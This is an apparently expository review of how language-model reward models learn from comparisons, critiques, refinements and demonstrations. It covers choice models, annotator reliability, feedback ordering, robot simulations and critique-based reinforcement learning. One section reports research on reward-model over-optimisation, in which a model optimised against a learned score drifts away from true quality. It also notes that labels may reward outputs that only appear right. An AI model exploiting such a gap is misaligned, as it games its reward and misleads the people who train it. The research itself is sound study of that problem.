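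The paper suggests that style may explain the lack of progress on subjective preferences. The models relied heavily on answer length early in training and less as the data grew, while many of the judges in the tests continued to reward longer answers. Correcting for length and formatting changed the results for crowdsourced and GPT-4 judgements. It made almost no difference for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from trained annotators with strict guidelines, and more training pairs didn't improve results on that dataset either. So style can't be the whole explanation, and the paper leaves the question open.

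They also argue that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better annotation than on more data. They point out that developers can now check maths, code and factual claims with rules or by looking up evidence, and rely on reward models much less for these tasks. This weakens the case for using comparisons alone, because the abilities that improved with more comparisons are largely those for which another type of feedback is available.

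The forum votes were still useful as preparation for other preference data. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the forum pairs. Accuracy on a code test was 69.3% with the forum pairs and 60.8% without them. When about 800,000 pairs from another dataset replaced HelpSteer2, the gap on the same test shrank, with scores of 73.5% and 72.2%.

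Liu and colleagues got strong results from much smaller models. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight reward models of up to 8 billion parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss alone. Seven learned only from the checked pairs, and the best averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks of reward-model accuracy. The eighth also learned from discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped, and averaged 88.6%. The best earlier open model in their comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%.

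The gains varied by ability. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, Liu and colleagues compared their eight models with o3-mini, an early-2025 model that reasons before it judges, at its highest effort setting. Their best model chose the right answer more often than o3-mini on knowledge (79.9% against 67.5%) and slightly more often on maths (89.3% against 87.5%), but less often on reasoning (78.6% against 89.8%) and code (85.7% against 100%). Scoring an answer directly seems to be less accurate when the judge has to work something out first.

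A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is also an unreliable guide to how well it trains a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built judges for creative writing that compared two stories and either gave only a verdict or wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs at every size, but the language models trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

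This result mildly supports simple comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference in results. The ratings came from a learned evaluator that gives only verdicts, and it may favour judges that do the same. A limited follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

### Making better comparisons

In experiments on an early version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model, while adding checked pairs brought steady gains. A model trained on about 290,000 of the checked pairs beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

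Slow returns from adding more comparisons also fit the scaling law that Aouad and colleagues tested on up to 300,000 comparisons. If the law held beyond that range, going from 300,000 to 30 million would raise its central term, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by only 17%. The same pattern appeared in their experiments when noise reversed a third of the labels, which suggests that random mistakes are tolerable. Consistent mistakes, such as a habit of picking the longer answer, don't average out over many pairs as random ones do. They may be why the unchecked pairs helped Liu and colleagues so little.

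Liu and colleagues then tested what makes a comparison better. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 and had the same annotators check new pairs under three conditions:

| What annotators had to work with | Average score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge this pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
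| The full protocol, with search engines and language models as tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have code run to see whether it worked. In a separate test, having language models check the pairs without human examples gained only 0.1.

This is probably the best evidence for comparison pairs as a training format. The notes contain criteria in ordinary language, and running the code is an automatic check, but the reward model trains only on the resulting pairs. A developer can therefore use richer information to create the pairs and still need only one loss. But the same experiment is evidence against collecting bare preferences, which achieved an eighth of the gain.

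Developers can also choose more carefully which pairs to ask about. In a simulation with 100 items, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested a method that favours pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict from the results so far. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual approach, random pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to recover the items' true values more accurately than the method did. But the simulation involved no language model, and a reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so savings this large may not carry over.

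### What pairs leave out

The main objection to this case is that turning rich feedback into pairs discards information. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* gives the example of merging ratings on several qualities into a single reward, which hides trade-offs such as the one between helpfulness and factual accuracy. HelpSteer2 has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but in the WorldPM experiments Wang and colleagues used only helpfulness to decide which answer won. If one answer was more helpful and the other more correct, the pair did not record that conflict. The loss may have been small here, because the helpfulness, correctness and coherence ratings mostly moved together.

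Some lost details, such as the strength of a preference, seem to matter little. Wang and colleagues tested whether close calls made worse training data by training separate models on pairs of forum replies with small and large gaps in votes. The model trained on pairs one or two votes apart reached 63.1% accuracy on human preferences, and the one trained on pairs at least eleven votes apart reached 62.5%. Their results differed by four or five points on two other benchmarks, but each model did better on one of them. This is weak evidence that developers can ignore the strength of a preference, because popular questions attract more votes, which makes the gap only a rough measure of how much better a reply is.

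A pair of answers can also contain more information than which one is better. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probability terms, so any opening they share cancels out. If an annotator corrects a date in the last sentence of a long answer, training acts only from that date onwards, and the pair shows where the mistake was without a critique. A preference between two independently written answers can't locate a mistake this way, because the answers differ in almost every sentence and the label doesn't identify which difference mattered. A model can therefore learn quite different amounts from two pairs in the same format, depending on whether they began as a refinement or a preference.

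The reason for a judgement is harder to preserve, because the label on a pair carries at most one bit. A model trained only on pairs has to infer the reason from many examples in which the same difference decided the judgement. A set of 26 million pairs may contain enough examples of common mistakes, but only a handful, or none, of rare ones such as recommending a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy.

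## The case that the benefit depends on what each type reveals

On a third view, the value of a second type of feedback depends on which explanations of a person's judgements each type can rule out, and how reliably people give it. Neither using several types nor using one is therefore better in itself. A few critiques would be worth adding if they taught a model about a mistake that hardly ever appears in its comparison pairs, but not if they only repeated what the pairs already show.

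This view comes from robotics, where researchers expressed it in math precise enough to calculate, at least in simple cases, when a second type of feedback helps.

### Every piece of feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. People don't always pick the best option, but they pick better ones more often:

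P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / [sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C]

C is the set of options, c is the option the person chose, and c′ stands for each option in turn. The reward function r, which the developer wants to learn, gives every behaviour a number for how much the person values it. The grounding function ψ translates an option into behaviour. For example, r can score an instruction such as "avoid the rug" only after ψ translates it into the paths that obey it. β is the person's reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become almost certain to choose the best option.

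With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. At β = 3, an option that is better by 1 is chosen 95% of the time, up from 73% at β = 1. Besides being convenient, the exponential form is the distribution that adds no further assumptions when a developer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average.

The types of feedback then differ in their options and in what those options stand for:

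| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The two behaviours shown | Itself |
| Improved version | The original and the improved behaviour | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | Itself |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | All behaviours that fit it, equally likely |
| Approval or disapproval | "Good" and "bad" | "Good": what the robot did. "Bad": what the person had expected instead |

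How much a person's feedback reveals depends heavily on how many options they could choose from. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. The person may care about keeping the robot off the rug, keeping the rug clean and getting the robot to its goal. If they prefer a path around the rug to one across it, their choice rules out the idea that crossing the rug is good. It reveals nothing about the goal if both paths reach it. A demonstration of the same path around the rug reveals more about the goal, because the person could have shown a path that stopped short of it and didn't.

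A refinement can be interpreted in two ways. Yu and colleagues paired it with the original answer, which treats it as a choice between two texts. A developer could instead treat it as a choice among all the edits the person might have made. This would extract more information from the same edit, but it is riskier because nobody observes which edits the person considered, and a wrong guess about them leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

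To combine types, the developer multiplies. If c₁ is a preference and c₂ a critique, then

P(r | c₁, c₂) is proportional to P(r) × P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r)

where P(r) is how probable the reward function seemed beforehand. Each type keeps its own options, grounding and β. The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known.

### Three hypotheses about one user

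Suppose a user wants an explanation of the Moon's phases for a child. A developer has three equally likely hypotheses about what this user values: brevity, accuracy, or accuracy along with something for the child to try.

The user compares a short, false answer with a longer, correct one and picks the longer one. Neither answer contains anything to try. Suppose a user who values brevity would make this choice with probability 0.1, and each of the other two kinds of user with probability 0.9. The choice then makes it unlikely that the user values brevity, and a few more like it practically rule that out. But the choice is equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so however often the developer repeats this comparison, they will still be at 50% each.

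The user then writes a critique asking for something the child can do. If the probability of that request is 0.8 when the user values activities and 0.2 otherwise, this single critique moves the two remaining hypotheses from even odds to four to one in favor of the user valuing activities.

The developer can also calculate in advance how much a piece of feedback is likely to reveal. This expected gain is the mutual information between the user's response and the user's values, measured in bits.

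| Feedback so far | Brevity | Accuracy | Something to try | Expected gain from the same comparison (bits) | Expected gain from a critique (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| One comparison | 5% | 47% | 47% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Five comparisons | under 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Five comparisons and one critique | under 1% | 20% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.18 |

At the start, the comparison is worth nearly twice as much as the critique. After a single answer, the critique is worth more. A study of which type is better would therefore get different results depending on how much the developer already knew.

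However, the example favours critiques less than it seems to, because a different comparison could also have separated the last two hypotheses. The developer could have asked users to compare two correct answers, only one of which includes the ball and the lamp. If users chose between those with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the comparison would be worth exactly as much as the critique. The developer could therefore have replaced the pair without changing the type of feedback, but would first have had to suspect that activities matter. In a critique, a user can bring up something that neither answer contains and that the developer never considered.

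A second type of feedback can also add nothing. If the user's comment had been "The short one is wrong", with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, it would have left the odds between accuracy and activities unchanged. An automatic check that counts sentences gives the same result whatever the user values, so it cancels out of the calculation.

Some comments only restate a choice the user has already made, so they add no new evidence. For example, a user might pick the longer answer and then write "I prefer the longer one". A developer who treated that comment as independent evidence would wrongly lower the probability that the user prefers brevity from 5% to under 1%. This is a practical risk with datasets such as HelpSteer3, whose comments justify preferences.

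Feedback types may also not be independent because people choose which type to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the sensible response. A robot that took into account that the person could have corrected it instead became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the switching off. But when the simulated person chose between the two responses at random, a robot that treated the choice as evidence drew badly wrong conclusions. Similarly, an annotator who rejects an answer instead of editing it may think it can't be fixed, or may just be tired.

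### When the assumed reliability is wrong

If a developer interprets feedback correctly, more of it can't, on average, reduce what the developer knows. Yet Yu and colleagues' Full run, which had every critique, refinement and preference, did worse than training on any single type. On this theory, either the feedback was misinterpreted or something went wrong in training.

The benefit may depend on how reliable each type of feedback is, which the formula represents with β. With a single type, a wrong β does limited damage to a reward model because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so training can compensate by widening or narrowing the gaps between scores. This no longer works when two types share one reward. If one type is more reliable than the other, treating them alike gives the less reliable one too much influence.

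Suppose the user above values only accuracy. The user chooses between two correct answers and picks the one without an activity, which favours the accuracy-only hypothesis by 9 to 1. The user then writes a hasty critique asking for an activity, which favours the wrong hypothesis by 4 to 1. Together, the choice and the critique still favour the accuracy-only hypothesis by 9 to 4. But if the developer assumes twice the true β for critiques, and treats the critique as a simple choice between asking and not asking, the critique's 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1, and the combined feedback favours the wrong hypothesis by 16 to 9.

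In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much such errors matter. They simulated people who guided a robot through small grid worlds with demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. One version of the robot assumed β = 1 throughout. Another first estimated β from 20 practice responses for which it was given the person's goal. When the feedback was poor, the robot with the estimated β learned much better rewards and did nearly as well as a robot given the true value.

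Overestimating reliability did more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the formula caps the probability of that choice under the true reward at exp(−β × gap), where β is the assumed reliability and the gap is how much worse the choice was than the best option. With a gap of 1, the cap is 37% if the developer assumes β = 1 and under 1% if they assume β = 5. At the higher value, a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward, whereas assuming too low a β only makes the robot slower to settle on a reward.

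Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that if a person never errs, the true reward is a best fit for any assumed β. Their proof omits the formula's denominator, and the claim doesn't hold in general, because a reward function that exaggerates the gap between two options fits a correct choice better than the true one does. The advice to choose a low β when unsure therefore rests more on the simulations than on the proof.

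Estimating β also helped with some errors that weren't random. It improved learning from simulated people who were short-sighted or who fixed on the most intense moment of an experience, but not from those who were too optimistic about what would happen. A developer can use a single reliability estimate to decide to trust a type of feedback less, but not to find the direction of its errors. An annotator's habit of rewarding length would presumably be hard to correct this way.

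In the same experiments, demonstrations revealed the most about the reward when people were highly reliable, but comparisons revealed more when people were unreliable, even though β was the same for both types. A person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible path, so an unreliable person will often show one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison restricts the choice to two paths that the developer has picked for being informative.

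A study with seven people gave similar results. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately used controls that slipped to make demonstrations hard to give, while comparisons were easy. Estimating β separately for each type improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which type to request next, because a robot that overestimates the reliability of clumsy demonstrations keeps requesting them.

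Yu and colleagues trained on all their pairs with the same loss, in effect assuming the same β for critiques, refinements and preferences. That may partly explain why the Full run did so badly on summaries. They didn't estimate reliability by type, so this remains a guess. A developer could easily test it by training on the same pairs with a separate β for each type in the reward model's loss.

### Demonstrations first, preferences after

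The order in which a developer collects feedback may matter if the value of a type of feedback changes as the developer learns more. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with demonstrations, which give a rough idea of everything the person wants. To settle the details, the robot then selects pairs of movements and asks which one the person prefers.

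The paper gives a mathematical argument that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, because the robot doesn't influence it. But the robot chooses its questions, and it can choose better ones after seeing the demonstrations. The argument is straightforward for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question for its immediate value, and the paper acknowledges that this method has no guarantee for the whole series.

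The advantage of collecting demonstrations first comes entirely from using them to choose which comparisons to ask people for. If the demonstrations and preferences are already in a dataset, multiplying their probabilities gives the same result in any order. In InstructGPT's training, the demonstrations similarly influenced which answers the contractors later compared.

In three simulated tasks, a single demonstration saved many questions:

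| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed for the same accuracy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

With the robot arm, three demonstrations worked less well than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, which are harder to give with an arm. Poor demonstrations made the robot more certain of a reward that was further from the true one, and the preferences then had to correct that error.

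Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preferences. The researchers chose these amounts to work about equally well with a simulated user. The participants judged that the arm did the task better after the mixed training, and more of them would choose that method again. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and when it learned only from demonstrations, it often gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that it never reached for the goal. They didn't find the mixed method easier, however, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

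The study also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. An older method selected questions whose answers the robot couldn't predict, so it often produced pairs that people couldn't tell apart either. If a car asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, the car can't predict the answer and learns nothing useful from it. Bıyık and colleagues instead selected questions by expected information gain in bits, which favours questions that are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. The robot learned faster in all four simulated tasks tested, and people found the questions easier. This improvement used preferences alone, so it is evidence for choosing better questions, not for adding a second type of feedback.

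Jeon and colleagues found the same order without imposing it. They let a program choose between demonstrations and comparisons at each step, based on which would narrow down the possible rewards more. It chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. The mixture produced a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone, and reached that accuracy in fewer steps than comparisons alone. The simulated people never made mistakes, though.

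That is also the condition under which Ghosal and colleagues found demonstrations most informative, but they reject "demonstrations first" as a general rule, because a robot should begin with comparisons when people demonstrate badly. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the mathematical argument compares two orders for feedback that the developer will collect in any case, and it treats the assumed reliability as correct. Ghosal and colleagues ask which type to request next when the developer can choose. A developer who already has demonstrations should use them before designing any questions, but this doesn't justify paying for demonstrations from people who are bad at giving them.

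### Six types in simulated control tasks

These experiments combined two or three types of feedback in small problems. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six types in ten simulated control tasks: six that involve moving a body such as a two-legged walker, one with a robot arm, and three in road traffic. Each task has a known reward, which the researchers used to generate the feedback and then hid from the learner.

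For each type they produced about 10,000 pieces of feedback, mostly on stretches of movement of up to 50 steps:

- ratings from 1 to 10, according to the reward that the stretch had earned
- comparisons between two stretches
- corrections, in which an expert controller started from the same position and did better
- demonstrations, which were the same expert stretches, paired with random behaviour instead of the original attempt
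- descriptions, which gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such descriptions

In one study, a reward model was trained on each type of feedback, and a controller was then trained against each reward model. Other types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions usually did best, but demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three tasks, some types produced a controller as good as the expert. In others, including the swimming task and one with a four-legged walker, every type did much worse than training on the true reward.

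The success of descriptions warrants some caution because a description in this experiment is a number computed from the true reward for a whole region of possible behaviour. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that people would find such a number hard to supply. It also has little in common with a critique in ordinary language.

They then added errors of comparable size to each type. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. But agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the controller performed. In the task with a simulated human body, controllers came close to expert level although their reward models agreed with the true reward less than in the other movement tasks. Moderate noise improved some controllers, especially with corrections, possibly because it stopped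 the reward model from relying on pairs that were almost equally good.

Metz and colleagues combined the types by putting the six reward models' scores on a common scale and averaging them. They also tried giving more weight to the models whose predictions were more certain in a given situation. The combination drew on six times as much feedback as a single type. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body has to run, it matched the best single type. In Walker2d, another running task, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes worse.

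The choice model implies multiplying the evidence from different types of feedback, so a type that reveals nothing about a question leaves the other types' conclusions intact. An average still includes the score that type's reward model produces for the question, and gives this baseless score as much weight as a well-founded one. Weighting by certainty should reduce the problem, but Metz and colleagues suspect that their measure of certainty was inaccurate. The Walker2d result is therefore stronger evidence against averaging separate reward models than against combining types in other ways.

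The paper also reports that selected combinations did better than full ones in preliminary tests. Those tests used only HalfCheetah and five of the six types, in groups of two, three or four, so no group contained all six. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone. Corrections were the weakest type in these tests, and groups that included them did worse. This fits the idea that a bad type can hurt more than its information helps. Leaving out a bad type requires knowing which one it is, which is easy to find out in a simulator with a known reward.

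### What does not carry over to language models

None of these experiments trained a language model. Metz and colleagues write that researchers still have to extend their results to language-model alignment, and there are several reasons to doubt that the numbers would hold for language models.

In most of the robot studies, the developer knows in advance what a person might care about, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and has to learn only a few weights. The developer can then list the candidate rewards and calculate how much the next question would reveal. Nobody has such a list for good answers in general. A reward model for text also usually produces one set of scores rather than a range of possible ones, so the developer can't easily tell which hypotheses are still possible. The expected gains in the table above could be calculated only because the example started with three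 hypotheses, one of which was true.

Demonstrations probably reveal less in text than in a grid world. A program can compare a demonstrated path with the other paths across a small grid and check that it is among the best. Someone who writes an example answer considers a handful of phrasings at most, so treating that answer as their choice from all possible texts would assume they had rejected millions of answers they never thought of.

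Critiques raise a different difficulty because their grounding function is hard to define. "Avoid the rug" divides paths into those that obey and those that don't, but "Too vague" doesn't divide answers so clearly, and the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in the example were assumed. In Yu and colleagues' method, Vicuna's rewrite provided the grounding by turning the comment into a specific answer.

The benefit of putting demonstrations first depends on choosing each question based on earlier answers. A robot that learns from one person can do this. But developers of language models often collect tens of thousands of judgements in large batches, so they can adjust their questions only between batches.

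The robot studies also assume a single person with a single reward. When annotators disagree because they want different things, a developer who uses the choice model might wrongly conclude that their feedback is unreliable and lower its β, because the model's hypotheses don't include groups with different wishes.

Estimating reliability separately for each type of feedback seems the easiest idea to transfer. A developer could tell annotators to judge by a stated rule, such as preferring the shortest correct answer, and count how often their preferences, ratings and critiques follow it. But annotators who follow a simple rule perfectly may still be poor judges of medical advice, so the developer would need a separate estimate for each kind of task.

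## Does a single type stop helping when data are ample?

If Yu and colleagues' original claim is right, a model's error should fall and then level off as a developer collects more of one type of feedback, and combining several types should lower it further. Testing this requires results at several amounts of data, but Yu and colleagues hardly varied the amount.

Later experiments found a plateau on maths problems with known answers, and adding critiques helped models improve past it. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because too little exploration can also cause a plateau. Yu and colleagues were writing about human preferences, for which there is much less evidence.

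### A simple model of the claim

The prediction can be written as a formula, where n is the number of judgements:

error = floor + spread / n

The floor is the error that remains however much feedback the developer collects. The spread determines how much error a shortage of data adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error after n pieces of feedback is 0.05 + 100/n with one type and 0.02 + 200/n with several. The combination has the larger spread because each type makes up only part of the data.

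| Judgements | One type (0.05 + 100/n) | Several types (0.02 + 200/n) | Several types with the same floor as one (0.05 + 200/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| 3,333 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.052 |

Using a single type of feedback works better than combining several below about 3,300 judgements, and worse above that. If both approaches have the same error floor, the single type works better at every dataset size, although its advantage eventually becomes too small to matter.

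The feedback itself can set a floor on the error that more data of the same type won't lower, as when a user's comparisons never distinguish between two explanations of what the user values. But a second type may also help without lowering the floor. Suppose the error after n judgements is 0.05 + 100/n with one type and 0.05 + 20/n with both. Combining them would cut the error from 0.15 to 0.07 at 1,000 judgements but by less than 0.001 at 100,000, so a developer with ample data could do without the second type.

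While a single type's error is still falling as data are added, a better result from several types at one dataset size doesn't show which approach would have the lower error with unlimited data. Once the single type's error has stopped falling, one better result is enough to show that the combination would, because in this model its error can only fall further as data are added.

### More comparisons and over-optimisation

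Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied which problems more comparisons can fix in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against each one using either PPO or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the smaller model scores highest.

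They measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting version by d, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The true score, which came from the six-billion-parameter model, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast errors in the learned score offset that gain. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and reaches α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the best attainable score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later used GPT-4 to judge answers and found that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO.

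Training reward models on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues later found a square-root-of-logarithm law, which has a fairly simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations better than a typical one. Even if every answer suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2.

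That curve never goes flat, but it rises so slowly that a developer could easily mistake it for a plateau. Aouad and colleagues also fitted three other formulas to their results, but they did not test one that levels off.

Neither study could have detected the most important limit here, which is that real annotators' labels can differ from what they want. In both studies, the reward model that supplied the labels also measured the true score, so the labels missed nothing that the score measured. Gao and colleagues note that human labellers may pick an option that only appears to match their intent, and they acknowledge that their experiment leaves this problem out. More comparisons from the same labellers would presumably repeat the mistake.

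Some over-optimisation can also be reduced without a second type of feedback. As the language model drifts during training, fresh comparisons of its current answers can correct the reward model's scores. If α and β stay the same in every round, the PPO formula implies that working in k rounds adds β × d × log k to the true score. This gain is calculated rather than measured, but collecting new comparisons is an obvious thing to try when a curve flattens.

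With real judgements, the WorldPM reward models stopped improving at predicting people's preferences as they were trained on more forum votes, but their developers did not train a version with a second type of feedback for comparison.

### A plateau on maths problems

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data directly in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value function. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An automatic check scored each response 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

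The training sets contained 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, peaked at 45–46% on 500 validation questions after about 120 training steps. Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before answering, levelled off at 65–67% after about 200 steps. Using eight times as many problems or training for longer made almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues then added critiques, in a method they call Critique-GRPO:

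1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and the check scores them.
2. If none is correct, the model revises its answers with the help of a critique of each, usually from GPT-4o.
3. The check scores the revisions, and a few join the group, correct ones first.
4. Training treats these revisions as if the model had written them without seeing a critique, and gives extra weight to tokens that it would rarely have chosen.

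As in DAIF, the critique's text is removed before training, and only the answer it led to is kept. The paper compares three types of critique. The first only states that the solution is incorrect, the second also gives the right final answer, and the third goes through the solution step by step. All the models in this table trained on 4,000 problems, and the scores are averages over eight tests, five in maths and three in science and general knowledge.

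| Feedback in training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Check only, GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Check only, modified GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Check and "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Check, "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Check and step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

With step-by-step critiques, the two models scored 4.4 and 3.8 points higher than with the better check-only method. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 77.6% with critiques and 73.7% with ordinary GRPO.

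The critique version was never trained on more than 4,000 problems, so it has no learning curve. That may not matter, because the check-only curve was already flat at that size. If so, critiques reduced the error that remained once more problems stopped helping. However, the plateau and the critique version's lead were measured on different test questions, and the lead depends heavily on two small tests. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, AMC 2023 (40 questions) and AIME 2024 (30 questions) account for more than four-fifths of the lead, or eleven more correct answers. With Qwen3-8B, they account for about two-thirds.

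A comparison with other groups' models also suggests that training on more problems with only numerical scores can't replace critiques. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base with critiques on 4,000 problems and compared it with three published versions that they say were trained on 46,000 problems with only numerical scores. The critique version did better on every shared test except AIME 2024, where it scored 30.0% and one of the others scored 33.4%. But the other groups also trained their versions differently.

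About two-fifths of the lead in the table appears when the model is told only "incorrect". The check's score of 0 already contains that information, so this part of the gain must come from making a second attempt and from how training uses that attempt. Step-by-step critiques added another 2.5 and 2.2 points, which is a better estimate of how much their content helped than the full lead.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B-Base:

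| Change to ordinary GRPO | Gain in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty for drifting from the starting model | 1.5 |
| Add revisions guided by critiques | 0.6 |
| Choose the better revisions | 0.7 |
| Give extra weight to unfamiliar tokens in the revisions | 3.1 |

The last gain depends on the critique-guided revisions, so critiques shouldn't be credited with only 0.6 points. But adding critiques and changing nothing else would have helped very little. Timing also mattered. The model averaged 47.1% when it used GRPO and supervised fine-tuning on these revisions together, but 43.2% when the fine-tuning came after ordinary GRPO had finished.

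### Learning from second attempts and from critiques

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how critiques can improve a model's first answer, since users rarely want to write a critique and wait for another attempt. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a prompt, received a critique from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and tried again.

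Their self-distillation method trains the learner to produce its second answer directly from the original prompt. Each second answer gets this weight:

weight = its score − average score of the first answers

Suppose a quarter of the first answers and all of the second answers are correct. Each second answer then has a weight of 0.75. If the formula instead subtracted the average of the second answers, every weight would be 0, and the learner would learn nothing from the second answers when the critiques were working best.

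Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique from the prompt and its own answer, alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The learner therefore has a whole critique to learn from even when its answer scores 0. After training, it can also critique and revise its own answers, although the gains from doing so levelled off after a few rounds.

Song and colleagues compared both methods with single-attempt GRPO and with two-attempt GRPO, which gives the learner the critique before its second attempt and rewards both attempts. The scores below are for the first attempt, without a critique. They are percentages, except for the two writing tests, which language models scored from 1 to 10. The maths results come from training on the DAPO problem set.

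| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
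| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were large on puzzles and modest in maths. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test problems resembled the training problems. A third baseline, Feedback Descent, uses feedback to improve text without changing the model. It did well only on LitBench, where it scored 8.25.

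Two-attempt GRPO used the same critiques, but on most of these tests its first attempts were no better than those of a model that never saw critiques. A second type of feedback can fail to help because the training method doesn't carry what the model learns from it over to the task the developer cares about.

Song and colleagues also replaced the critiques with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tests they tried, MATH500 and Knights and Knaves, so the content of the critiques mattered there too.

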